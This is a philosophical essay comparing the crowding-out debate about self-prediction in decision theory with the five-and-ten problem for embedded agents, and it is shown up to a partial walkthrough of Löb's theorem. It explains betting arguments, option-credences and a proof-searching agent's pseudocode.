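# Self-prediction in embedded agency and in philosophy: one problem or two?

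## The two debates and what it would mean for them to be the same

In the theory of choice, self-prediction means forming beliefs about what you yourself will do. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued over whether someone can assign a probability to her own choice while she is still making it. Around 2012, researchers in AI safety, who study how to build artificial agents that do what people want, ran into a puzzle of their own. They found that a program that can prove facts about its own code may take five dollars when it could have had ten. In both cases, an agent knows, or might know, something about its own future action, and this knowledge complicates the choice. It is less clear whether the two debates are about the same problem.

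### Two bills on a table

An agent may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and she cares only about how much money she gets. Obviously she should take the ten. Safety researchers call this the five-and-ten problem. It is a useful example because nobody needs a theory to find the right answer, so if a theory has trouble with it, the difficulty lies in something other than comparing the two amounts.

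Her *options* are the acts she is choosing among, here taking the five and taking the ten. *Deliberation* is the process of settling which one to perform. A *credence* is a degree of confidence, written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 0.5 in rain thinks rain is as likely as not. An *option-credence* is an agent's credence, while she is deliberating, that she will perform a given option.

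The *expected utility* of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how likely she thinks it is if she performs that option:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

A is the option, o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is how much she values o, and P(o | A) is her credence in o given A. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the ten-dollar bill is a worthless forgery, taking it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Taking the five has an expected utility of 5, so she should still take the ten.

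The philosophers ask whether she can think it 70% likely that she will take the ten while she is still deciding whether to take it. Liu and Price (2019) use the same figure to introduce the dispute in *Heart of DARCness*. A friend across the table can easily hold such a credence, perhaps because he has seen her grab the wrong bill before when half asleep. It is odd for her to hold it, because she would be treating something that is hers to decide as a matter for evidence. But it would also be odd if she couldn't. The philosopher Alan Hájek, whose 2016 objections Liu and Price quote at length, points out that a deliberating agent is uncertain what she will do, that probability is our best theory of uncertainty, and that she typically has better evidence about her own will than any onlooker.

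The safety researchers ask something else. Replace the woman with a program that has access to its own source code and plenty of time. The program can work out which bill it will take, just as it can work out other consequences of the code. Say it finds that it will take the ten. What should it expect from the five? It needs some figure, because the reason for taking the ten was that the five is worth less. The usual definition of a conditional credence is a ratio:

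P(o | A) = P(o and A) / P(A)

If the program is certain that it will not take the five, then the denominator, P(A), is 0 for that act, and so is the numerator. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the estimate is then 0/0, which is undefined.

A program that reasons in sentences instead of probabilities gets too many answers about what would follow from an action it does not take. In standard logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. So once it is settled that the program does not take the five, "if it takes the five, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the five, it gets a million dollars" are both true. The wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared, gives a plain-language version of the problem under the heading *5-and-10*. An agent imagines taking the five, remembers that it is a money-optimizer, infers that five dollars must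 be more than ten, and takes the five. In the formal version, a program can reach the same choice without any mistake in reasoning. By way of Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, it can find a valid proof that the ten would bring it nothing. The proof is valid only because the program takes the five after finding it.

### What deliberation crowds out

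Isaac Levi gave the philosophers' debate its slogan, that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguished two readings of this crowding-out thesis:

- The *weak thesis*: while choosing, an agent does not give probability 0 or 1 to any of her options.
- The *strong thesis*: while choosing, an agent gives her options no probabilities at all.

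An agent at the table who is certain that she will take the ten is a counterexample to both theses, while one who gives it a credence of 0.7 is a counterexample only to the strong thesis. Rabinowicz lists Shackle, Ginet, Pears, Goldman, Jeffrey, Schick and Levi among those who have held the weak thesis, though their versions differ. On some, the deliberator cannot be certain of her choice, and on others she cannot believe or know that she will make it. The main defenders of the strong thesis, Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, argued largely from the bets that a deliberator would or would not accept. Rabinowicz rejects the strong thesis.

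The strong thesis covers only the choice the agent is making now. If someone will lay out the same two bills tomorrow, Levi lets her hold a credence today about which she will take, just as she may hold one about her friend's choice. (In 1978 Spohn seems to have considered a wider ban that also covered future acts, but he had dropped it by 1999.) The thesis also allows conditional credences, such as a 40% credence that she will take the five given a bad night's sleep.

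In another direction the thesis reaches further than it first appears to. Suppose her credence that she will buy lunch is 0.9 given that she takes the ten and 0.1 given that she takes the five, and suppose that her overall credence in buying lunch is 0.66. Then only one credence in taking the ten fits:

(0.66 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.7

So if she has no credence in taking the ten, she can't have one in buying lunch, or in anything else whose probability depends on which bill she takes. Rabinowicz gives the general formula and cites both Spohn and Levi for the point.

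All of this is compatible with people being able to predict themselves. Rabinowicz finds a milder reading more plausible. On this reading, the prediction is available to an agent as a believer but not as a chooser, and she can switch freely between the two roles. A defender of the strong thesis then has to explain why the prediction must be kept out of her choosing.

Levi thought this mattered a great deal, especially for game theory. Game theorists often assume that every player's rationality is common knowledge. Each player then knows that she is rational, so if she can work out which acts are irrational, she knows that she will not perform them. The weak thesis rules out this knowledge. Rabinowicz doubts that the damage would be dramatic, since for one-shot games it is mostly enough that players have the right beliefs about each other. He is less sure about results that start from a probability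 distribution over everyone's acts, including the player's own.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

The safety researchers came to the problem of the two bills by a different route, starting from the relation between an agent and its surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant explain this relation with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pixels. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. In principle, he can simply find out what score each possible input would produce, then use the best input.

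Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, and she has no function that she can give inputs to. The act she performs is itself a fact about her environment. Since she will perform only one act, it is unclear what it means for her to choose one that is "better than the rest".

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, and so could not be part of any environment it considers. Emmy is an *embedded agent*: she is part of the environment she reasons about, and she can reason about herself as she does about anything else. She is also smaller than her environment, is made of the same sort of parts, and has no clean boundary where input and output take place. In the choice between the bills, it is mainly her reasoning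 about herself that causes trouble. Alexei would enter "five" and read off 5, then enter "ten" and read off 10, whereas Emmy may discover which bill she is going to take before she has finished comparing them.

The deliberator in the philosophical debate is a human being, and so is an embedded agent too. Demski and Garrabrant ask how real-world agents manage to take the ten when nobody can say how they should calculate that choice. They see the puzzle as a sign that the basic concepts of rational agency are wrong, or at least do not carry over to agents like Emmy, and that developers who build powerful systems on those concepts will be in a bad position. They do not expect a future AI system to lose money because of a stray theorem.

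### Two literatures, 1977 to 2019

Shackle raised doubts about foreseeing one's own choice in 1958, before the argument about probabilities began. Spohn brought the question into formal decision theory in 1977, in an article on generalizing Leonard Savage's model of choice. Levi's "Rationality, Prediction, and Autonomous Choice" followed in 1989. A year later Brian Skyrms took the opposite course in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, where an agent deliberates in steps and her probabilities for her own acts change at each step. Rabinowicz critically examined Spohn and Levi in 2002, and Hájek and then Liu and Price returned to the dispute in the following decade.

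The work in AI safety began as a success story. Vladimir Slepnev, posting on LessWrong as cousin_it, described in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) a deterministic program that sits inside a larger program and can read the source code of both. It searches for proofs of the form "if I return this act, the world returns that payoff", and then returns the act with the highest payoff found. Slepnev was pleased with it, since here was an agent with complete knowledge of itself that could still consider acts it was not going to perform. Benja Fallenstein noticed the weak spot, that a valid proof might mislead such an agent, and Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, constructed a case in which it does and the agent collects 5 instead of 10. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the theory of choice behind these programs.)

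The puzzle is therefore slightly older than 2013, the date it is usually given. That date comes from Fallenstein (2013), *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a two-page note from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley. Fallenstein attributed the problem to comparing acts. An agent avoids it if it needs only a proof that its chosen act will reach a fixed goal, because it never has to evaluate an act it does not perform. Benson-Tilsen (2014) then analysed proof-searching agents "with too much self-knowledge", and in 2019 Demski and Garrabrant used the choice between the two bills as their main illustration of why an embedded agent has difficulty reasoning about its own alternatives. Their bibliography includes two classics of philosophical decision theory, Robert Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem and Allan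 Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 paper, but nothing by Spohn, Levi, Skyrms or Rabinowicz.

### Premises, failure, remedies

Asking whether two problems are the same is not much use until we say in what respect. Three respects matter here, and each gives a test.

- *Premises.* Do both problems start from the same assumptions about what the agent knows of her act, how she comes to know it, and what makes an act an option? There is room for disagreement on the last point alone. Levi holds that an act which the agent is sure she will not perform is no longer an option for her. Demski and Garrabrant leave the five on the table after the agent has ruled it out, and want to know what it would have been worth.
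- *Failure.* Does the same thing go wrong? An agent might end up with no estimate for one of the bills, or with a false estimate, or with five dollars in her hand. These are different misfortunes, and the last is the only one that costs her money.
- *Remedies.* Would a repair for one problem also repair the other? One might forbid the agent to predict her act, or let her predict it but never with certainty, or change how she evaluates the acts that she does not expect to perform.

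Two problems can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a credence conditional on an act A is defined as a ratio with P(A) as the denominator. The ratio has no value when P(A) is 0, as it is for a program that has proved it will not take the five. It also has no value when P(A) does not exist, as is the case for a deliberator if the strong thesis is true. Spohn saw this second case in 1978 as a difficulty for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which relies on conditional credences. The calculation fails at the same point for both agents but from opposite premises, since the program is certain about its act and the deliberator has no credence in hers. The shared failure and the opposite premises do not settle whether one remedy would work for both.

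Some of the disagreement may also be about words. Liu and Price think this of the philosophers' own dispute. The crowding-out thesis is trivially false if a leftover record of what the agent expected yesterday counts as a "credence", or if a woman and the phone that predicts her breakfast order count as one "extended agent". These distinctions are harder to keep clear with a program, since the part that predicts and the part that chooses may be a few lines apart in the same code. Two people could agree about every step the program executes and still disagree on the premises test, because one means the whole program by "the agent" and the other means only the part that chooses.

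## Why Spohn and Levi deny probabilities to a deliberator's own options

The case for the strong thesis starts from the idea that you can measure someone's credence, or degree of belief, by offering her bets and seeing which ones she takes. Frank Ramsey built his theory of subjective probability on this idea in 1926, and Spohn and Levi both rely on it. They argue that the method fails when she is betting on a choice she is still making. They also argue that she doesn't need a credence about that choice, because it would not help her make it.

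A *betting rate* is the price of a bet divided by its prize, for a bet that the agent would as willingly buy as sell. In an example from Rabinowicz, someone who would buy or sell a bet for 90 when the prize is 200 has a betting rate of 90/200 = 0.45. If that is also her credence, the bet is worth nothing to her on average:

0.45 × (200 − 90) + 0.55 × (−90) = 0

Only the ratio of price to prize counts, so she should be just as indifferent about paying 9 for a prize of 20, at least while the sums are small enough that every dollar matters to her equally.

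### Spohn's bets

Spohn argued in 1977 that when an agent bets on her own act, the ratio between price and prize no longer matters. She only needs to consider her net gain, the prize minus the price. Rabinowicz illustrates this with two acts, A and B, where A is worth 4 less to her than B. If she bets that she will do A and then does it, she gets the net gain in addition to A's value, so if the net gain is above 4, she does better by betting and doing A than by doing B.

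| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Net gain | Betting and doing A, compared with just doing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 2/3 | 5 | 1 better |
| 4 | 6 | 2/3 | 2 | 2 worse |

She should accept the bet that costs 10 and do A, but decline the bet that costs 4 and do B. The ratio is two thirds for both bets, so no ratio separates the bets she would buy from the bets she would sell. She therefore has no betting rate for A, and if a credence is a betting rate, she has no credence in A either.

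Rabinowicz objects that this assumes she is certain to do A once she has bet on it. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.2 probability that she will pay the 10 and then do B anyway. Compared with doing B without betting, she has a 0.8 probability of ending up 1 better off and a 0.2 probability of ending up 10 worse off, an average loss of 1.2. She should decline the bet, even though its net gain is above 4.

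Her certainty might come from being certain that she is rational. But if she can also work out which act is rational, she is then certain which act she will perform, which contradicts the weak thesis. Spohn can hardly have meant to defend the strong thesis by giving up the weak one. Control over the act is not enough to make her certain either, because she may know that she will do A if she decides to and still not know whether she will decide to after placing the bet.

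The argument also works with a weaker assumption, though, and Rabinowicz makes the repair himself. Suppose that before anyone offers a bet, the deliberator thinks she is unlikely to do A. When someone offers her the bet that costs 10, she comes to think that she will probably accept it and that, having accepted it, she will probably do A. The offer has raised her credence in A, so we cannot infer her earlier credence from her reaction to the offer.

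In this form the argument also rules out credences about later choices, which Levi wants her to have. A bet on something she will do next week would also give her a reason to do it, so by the same reasoning she has no credences about next week's choices. It may help to imagine that she forgets the bet as soon as she places it. Then it gives her no motive next week, and the price she would pay today can reflect what she expects to do. A defender of the strong thesis can then add that forgetting does not help with the choice she is making now, because she settles the bet and the act at the same moment and has no time to forget.

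Rabinowicz accepts that if every credence is a betting rate, a deliberator has no credences in her options. But he concludes that not every credence is a betting rate. Hájek gives an everyday example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, and he pictures himself still awake at five in the morning. Nobody would infer from this that he had no credence about falling asleep before he heard of the million.

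Rabinowicz also looks for a bet that would not change the agent's motives. Suppose her credence that she will take the ten-dollar bill is 0.7, and someone asks her to commit to a bet that pays 10 if she does, without telling her whether she will be the buyer or the seller. At a price of 7, each side of the bet is worth 0 to her. At a price of 6, buying is worth 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1 and selling is worth −1. If she has no idea which side she will get, and judges the commitment by the side that is worse for her, she will accept it only at 7. The ratio of price to prize, 7/10, then equals her credence. Because she doesn't know which side she will be on, the commitment gives her no new reason to take the bill or to leave it.

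He admits that such complete ignorance is rare. The rule of judging by the worse side is also disputed, and under Levi's own rule for such cases she should refuse. So this is not a practical way to find out anyone's option-credences, but it does show that those credences can have some connection with betting even if they are not betting rates.

### Levi's argument, with the two bills

Levi reached the strong thesis by another route, in papers of 1989 and 1991. He defended it against Rabinowicz in a contribution to a volume for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). His argument works well on the two bills. Suppose the woman at the table can buy a bet that pays $2 if she takes the ten, and that the bet also costs $2. She is now choosing a bill and choosing whether to bet, so she has four options:

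| | Buys the bet | Declines the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the ten | 10 + 2 − 2 = 10 | 10 |
| Takes the five | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 |

At a price of $2, buying the bet and taking the ten ties for best with declining the bet and taking the ten. At any lower price she would do best to buy the bet and take the ten, and at any higher price she would do better to decline it. The most she will pay is therefore the whole prize, so her betting rate for taking the ten is 1. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will take the ten and not the five.

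Levi then applies the weak thesis, that an act she is certain not to perform is not one of her options. This removes the five and leaves only the ten. The same thing happens in every choice where she prefers one option, so her rational options are all the options she has, and the rules of rational choice never exclude anything. Levi calls such rules vacuous. He wants an agent to be able to use them to police herself, which requires that they sometimes rule out something she could have chosen. He therefore keeps the weak thesis and gives up the option-credences.

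Rabinowicz accepts that the woman would be willing to take the ten *and* buy the bet, but he denies that she must therefore be willing to buy the bet on its own. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he is unsure whether he will swerve. Likewise, if the woman's credence in taking the ten is only 0.7, then paying $2 for a bet that returns $2 if she takes it loses her 60 cents on average, since 0.7 × 2 − 2 = −0.6.

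Levi answered that his example leaves no room for that doubt. "Take the ten and buy the bet" is one of her options, and by an option he means something she is sure to carry out if she chooses it. If she has to consider the bet by itself, uncertain which bill she will pick up, she is treating the choice of bill as out of her control. She is then no longer deliberating about it, and the thesis applies only to people who are deliberating. He also denied that she has a betting rate "period", because what she will pay depends on what else she can do.

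Neither Levi nor Rabinowicz clearly wins this exchange, partly because they agree about more than it suggests. Levi says, much as Rabinowicz does, that if there is a betting rate while the agent is deciding, we can't infer from it how strongly she believes that she will take the ten. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why with a table of four outcomes, much like the one above, in which the agent's credence in her own act does not appear. She can make sure of the prize by choosing the ten, so she would pay up to $2 whether her credence in taking it was 0.7 or 0.99. We can infer from that price which bill she prefers, but not how confident she is that she will take it.

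Rabinowicz noticed an awkward consequence of Levi's method. He replaces the five with another ten and lets her bet on taking the left-hand bill or the right-hand bill, but not on both. Taking the left-hand bill with a bet on it is as good as anything else she can do, even when the bet's price equals its prize, and the same is true of the right-hand bill. Both betting rates therefore come out as 1, but she can't coherently be certain of each of two acts when she can perform only one. Levi replied that no rational agent would pay the full prize for both bets, and that her preferences settle only the rate for "one bill or the other". This doesn't seem to address the case, since Rabinowicz lets her buy only one bet. Still, the tie may not count against Levi's conclusion. Rabinowicz remarks that it would be a shorter argument for the strong thesis, because it raises a problem for option-credences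 without the premise that certainty removes an option.

Hájek objects to a different step of the argument. A deliberator who is certain that she will choose rationally may still have to find out which option is the rational one, and until she does, several options remain possible as far as she knows. Finding out takes no time with two banknotes but may take weeks with two job offers. Levi could say that he is describing an ideally rational agent, who sees the answer at once. Hájek replies that such an agent never deliberates, so the slogan should be that rationality crowds out deliberation.

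He also objects to the premise that certainty removes an option. A diner who is certain that he will order the red wine is still able to order the white. Levi can accept this, because he counts an act as an option only if it is both within the agent's power and compatible with what she fully believes. Rabinowicz grants Levi the premise for the sake of argument but calls it controversial, and suggests a safer one, that an act is not an option if the agent believes she would not do it even if she seriously considered it. Under the safer premise, if someone is sure that she won't take the five only because she is sure that she won't consider it, the five is still an option for her.

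### Serious possibility, and a concession

In 2007 Levi complained that Rabinowicz had made the weak thesis too strong. Levi himself calls part of this complaint a quibble. The woman at the table may be certain that she will take one bill or the other, and she then already assigns probability 1 to a claim about her choice.

Levi calls a proposition a *serious possibility* for someone if it is compatible with everything she fully believes. A serious possibility can have a probability of 0. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads might never settle at one half, although the probability of that is 0. Levi's own weak thesis is only that an agent who is choosing must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, so she may give an option a probability of 0, provided that she does not rule it out.

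This restatement opens a gap in his main argument. She loses the five as an option only if she is absolutely certain that she will take the ten. A betting rate of 1 shows at most that her credence in taking the ten is 1, and on Levi's account a credence of 1 can fall short of absolute certainty. Levi tries to close the gap by saying that she will pay exactly the full prize, not the full prize less an infinitesimal amount. But someone who gives probability 1 to the coin's settling at one half would also pay the full prize for a bet on it, at least if her probabilities are ordinary real numbers. So the step from the price to absolute certainty needs more support than he gives it. Perhaps this matters little for the two bills, since it is hard to imagine why anyone would give the five a probability of 0 without also ruling it out.

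In the same paper, Levi says that neither he nor Spohn meant that an agent with betting rates for her own options contradicts herself, as Rabinowicz had understood them. In Levi's view, she can have option-credences and be coherent, but they are a "useless epiphenomenon" that accompanies deliberation without contributing to it. She should not have option-credences that she uses to calculate expected values, and hence to set her betting rates. Levi admits that he had left this condition out of his earlier statements and that he cannot blame Rabinowicz for missing it. He adds that it would not even be contradictory to hold that every choice has just one option. A theory of rational choice would then have no use, and he takes that to be reason enough to reject the idea.

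### Whether option-credences are any use

If credences about one's own options are coherent, the strong thesis depends heavily on the claim that they are useless. Spohn made that claim in 1977 and later told Rabinowicz that it made the thesis so intuitively plausible. An agent needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like the results, and then she performs the act she likes most. The ten is worth ten dollars to the woman at the table whether she thinks it 10% or 90% likely that she will take it. Since no one could infer this probability from her choices or preferences, Spohn sees no sense in attributing one to her.

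One of Rabinowicz's three replies is that Spohn would need to show that option-credences do some harm. If a deliberator had a well-founded credence this morning about which bill she would take, and has learned nothing since that undermines it, its uselessness is a poor reason to give it up.

His other two replies describe possible uses for option-credences. A deliberator could use them to decide where to spend her time, since an unattractive-looking option that she is unlikely to choose may not deserve much thought. They may also help to explain why some decisions are unstable. As she leans towards an act, she becomes more confident that she will perform it, and sometimes that confidence is evidence of something that makes the act less attractive, as in the Death in Damascus puzzle.

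In a comment that Rabinowicz prints in a note, Spohn objects that both uses belong to a theory of how people deliberate rather than to decision theory. He thinks decision theory is quite unsuited to describing deliberation and that nobody has an adequate theory of it. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because Spohn's point is about how much an option is worth and Rabinowicz's examples are about how someone compares options. An agent could spend less time on the five-dollar option because she is unlikely to take it, and still value it at exactly five dollars.

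Even some opponents of the strong thesis agree with Spohn about the worth of an option. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Liu and Price discuss in *Heart of DARCness*, rejects the thesis but says it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". Hájek is less willing to agree. He cites Jeffrey's decision theory, whose ratios, taken at face value, cannot be formed without option-credences. But he would prefer to treat conditional credences as basic, and Ramsey had already noted that someone can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without any definite degree of belief in *p*. So Jeffrey's theory does not seem to be Hájek's best evidence that option-credences have a role.

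Hájek has a better reply in an argument he takes from Edward Elliott. In the standard theory of choice, an agent's preference about whether it rains tomorrow makes no difference to what she should choose, since nothing she does will affect the weather. She may still have that preference. Similarly, option-credences might exist even if they play no part in choosing. Hájek thinks a credence mainly records how uncertain someone is, and that guiding action is secondary. Levi is a pragmatist about belief and would reject this order, so the example about banknotes won't settle their disagreement. He thinks probability judgments exist to help evaluate options, including ways of conducting an inquiry, and that a probability that cannot do this has no use.

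### Credences that disappear and come back

Hájek's positive case against the thesis begins with the gaps it would leave in a person's beliefs. You are going to have red or white wine with dinner tonight, and this afternoon your credence in red is one half. According to the strong thesis, that credence vanishes when you open the menu and begin to deliberate, and returns once you have made up your mind. But Bayesians usually hold that credences should change only in response to evidence, and opening a menu need not give you any evidence about what you will order.

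The gap also conflicts with the Reflection Principle, Bas van Fraassen's rule that your credence now should equal the credence you expect to have later. You cannot expect to have any particular credence at seven o'clock if you know you will have none then. And suppose you read about an unnamed person's habits and preferences, form a view about what she will order, and then find out that she is you. It would be strange if that discovery left you with no opinion.

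Liu and Price answer that such gaps are an ordinary effect of thinking things over. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she came across new evidence, and she is now pacing the garden, still thinking about it. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, but she has not yet settled on a new figure. They call this a benign updating gap. Any reasoner who takes time to update will have such gaps, and they say a formal theory that cannot accommodate them is at fault. Miss Marple will also violate the Reflection Principle if she knows before lunch that she will spend the afternoon reconsidering.

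The comparison is a good answer to the complaint that gaps are bizarre, but it explains less about why *deliberation* should cause one. Liu and Price acknowledge that Miss Marple is reconsidering because she has new evidence, while the diner has only opened a menu. A gap of this kind also depends on how the reasoner works. Liu and Price imagine a creature that decides by tossing a coin inside its head and can go on estimating the chance of heads while the coin is in the air. A second creature does have a gap, because it decides by unplugging its whole processor and tossing that, and it cannot estimate anything until the processor is back in place. If human beings have gaps merely because they cannot do two things at once, the strong thesis is a fact about human attention, and a faster or better-organised reasoner might not have gaps.

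Some of Hájek's other examples are harder to explain as updating. At seven o'clock you can still judge that you are more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that you are very unlikely to order a shot of petrol. A defender can point out that having red wine and port entails having red wine, so you can see which is likelier without assigning a probability to either. Levi could also say that if you are certain you won't order the petrol, it is not one of your options. But Hájek also describes someone choosing between two universities. While she is still undecided, one of the deans raises his offer by $10,000. It is natural for us, and for her, to say that she is now more likely to accept his offer than she was a minute ago.

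### Evidence about oneself

The dean's offer makes acceptance more likely by giving her a reason to accept. Evidence from someone's past behaviour doesn't work this way. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), accepts most of Hájek's criticisms of the arguments for the thesis. But she thinks he missed the importance of this evidence because his examples, such as ordering wine, take no willpower, and she sees the real puzzle in acts that do.

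Vavova's main example comes from Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking about running a marathon, and she has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing she will stick to the training would go against her evidence, but if she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. People make similar resolutions when they marry or try to give up smoking, and Vavova does not want to call them all irrational or insincere.

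Vavova contrasts the woman with the poor training record with a runner who never skips training but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But whether the first woman keeps training is up to her, while the lottery result is not up to the other runner. If the first woman treats her own perseverance like a lottery draw, she gets the facts wrong and may bring about the failure she predicts. She should still take her record into account. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can avoid trying in a stressful month and arrange support. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not crowd it out.

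Vavova only sketches how deliberation would complicate prediction. Perhaps the woman's credence can differ from the 30% chance, though this would violate the usual principle that credences should follow known chances. Or perhaps a record of one's own choices is weaker evidence than the odds in a lottery, so she should be less sure that 30% is right. Neither proposal obviously leaves her without a credence. Vavova also says that deliberation complicates prediction only to the extent that the act is hard to do. Nobody finds it hard to pick up a ten-dollar bill, so Vavova's view barely applies to the woman at the table.

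That woman is the kind of person discussed in *Prediction and Decision*, a 2026 draft by Pamela Hieronymi. Hieronymi observes that philosophers have concentrated on the unhappy cases, such as a procrastinator who predicts he will not write a review he has good reason to write. She starts with people who predict they will do what they have strong reason to do, and hopes to learn from them where people like the procrastinator go wrong.

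In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price defend a version of the crowding-out thesis that would also apply to easy acts. It rests on an observation by Roy Edgley that Richard Moran developed in 2001. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you consider whether it is raining. You don't look for signs that you believe it, as you might if asked about somebody else. Philosophers call the question about your belief *transparent* to the question about the weather. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do now, you normally consider what to do, and once you have decided, you know the answer.

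They illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the proprietor asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He decides about today and predicts about tomorrow, and his predictions are always wrong. After a week, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. While he is deciding, he has no separate way to answer the second question. He could consult his record of past breakfasts, but then he would be studying himself as he might study another guest, and he would have stopped making up his mind.

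On this account, deliberation crowds out credences that rest on evidence about oneself, but not a credence that the agent has reached by deliberating. Someone who has weighed the two bills may be leaning strongly towards the ten, and Liu and Price do not object if she expresses this as a credence of 0.7. Joyce does express it this way, because he thinks of a decision as a belief that makes itself true. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. The abstract of *Deliberation and Prediction*, the 2018 preprint of their paper on Ramsey and Joyce, calls such disagreements largely "terminological, or model-relative". Ramsey's theory has no place for an option-credence because it defines a credence as a disposition to choose among bets, but it is easy to build a different theory that has one.

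This seems right about Joyce and Levi. It is less convincing for Rabinowicz and Vavova, who think that evidence about oneself can improve a decision while it is still open. Liu and Price might answer that the would-be runner stops deliberating for a moment when she looks at her record, and starts again when she uses what she has learned. The disagreement would then be about where one episode of deliberation ends and another begins, which could well be a matter of words again. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) takes up a related claim that is clearly not a matter of words. The claim is that if an agent is free to choose, then nobody can always predict her act, even with full information about her and her situation and even if she does not choose at random. This would limit what onlookers can predict as well, and neither Levi nor Spohn needs it.

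### The versions that are left

Nobody in this exchange still needs to defend the claim that option-credences are incoherent. Levi disowned it, and the betting arguments support it only if every credence is a betting rate. The arguments do support the claim that offering a deliberator ordinary bets on one of her options cannot reveal how likely she thinks it is. Rabinowicz and Hájek can accept this. This limit on measurement matters less for a program than for a person, because if a program stores a probability for its own next act, a programmer can read the number without offering any bets.

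It is more widely accepted that an option does not become better or worse merely because the agent expects to choose it. Spohn, Levi and Joyce all hold this, and it is compatible with Rabinowicz's uses for option-credences. The claim needs some care when the agent's choice is evidence about something else she cares about, as in Death in Damascus, but it seems beyond dispute when she is choosing between two bills on a table. It also allows her any option-credence she likes, as long as she doesn't use it to value her options.

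Liu and Price defend a version that really does restrict belief, and it is the best remaining defence of something like the strong thesis. It treats an agent as someone who takes responsibility for what she does and believes. Anyone applying it to a program must first say which part of the program, if any, takes that responsibility, and whether a calculation from the program's own code counts as evidence about the program or as part of its deliberation.

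Levi's weak thesis does not mention betting, and it holds if an option must be compatible with what the agent fully believes. If an option is anything the agent is able to do, as Hájek thinks, she can be certain that she will not take the five and still have it as an option. When the thesis is restated in terms of serious possibility, as Levi words it, even a credence of 1 in taking the ten need not violate it. But if she proves that she will take the ten and fully believes it, she does violate the thesis, because she has ruled out taking the five.

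## How a program that reasons by proof ends up taking five dollars

A person could hardly prove that she is about to take a ten-dollar bill, but a program can try to prove what it will do, because its next action follows from its code. In the example that Demski and Garrabrant use to explain the five-and-ten problem, this ability leads the program to take five dollars when it could have taken ten.

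### Two short programs

One program stands for the table with the two bills, and the other is the agent:

```
Universe():
    if Agent() = 10: return 10
    if Agent() = 5:  return 5

Agent():
    for a long but limited time, search for proofs of sentences like
        "if Agent() = 5, then Universe() = x, and
         if Agent() = 10, then Universe() = y"
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
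    if the search found a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent takes ten dollars unless it can prove that taking five pays more. Anyone reading the code would expect it to find no such proof, and so to take the ten.

Neither program takes any input, so the code alone determines what each will return. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), another early LessWrong post, points out how odd it is that we still want to describe the agent as controlling the result.

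The agent's sentences mention both programs, so the agent needs its own code. It can't contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would need to contain another, and so on. Programmers solve this with *quining*. The program stores a text with a gap in it and an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of that text. Carrying out the instruction produces the program's entire code. The agent then reasons about the code without running it. If it ran the universe, the universe would run the agent, which would run the universe again, and neither would finish.

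### Löb's theorem

The agent looks for proofs in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in such a system is a finite string of symbols. Since strings can be coded as numbers, arithmetic can express claims about what arithmetic proves. Logicians write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is then

□(□P → P) → □P

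In words, if the system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.

A sound system can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P, even though □P → P seems to express no more than trust in the system's own proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If the system could still prove that a proof of the hypothesis would guarantee its truth, then by Löb's theorem it would prove the hypothesis itself, which a sound system cannot do because the hypothesis is false.

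The proof of the theorem is short but requires a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P", and suppose the system proves □P → P.

1. If S is provable, then the system can also prove that S is provable, since it can check the proof. From this and S it can prove P. So □S → □P.
2. By the supposition, □P → P. So □S → P.
3. But "□S → P" is just what S is, so the system has proved S.
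4. S is therefore provable, the system can check that it is, and with step 2 it proves P.

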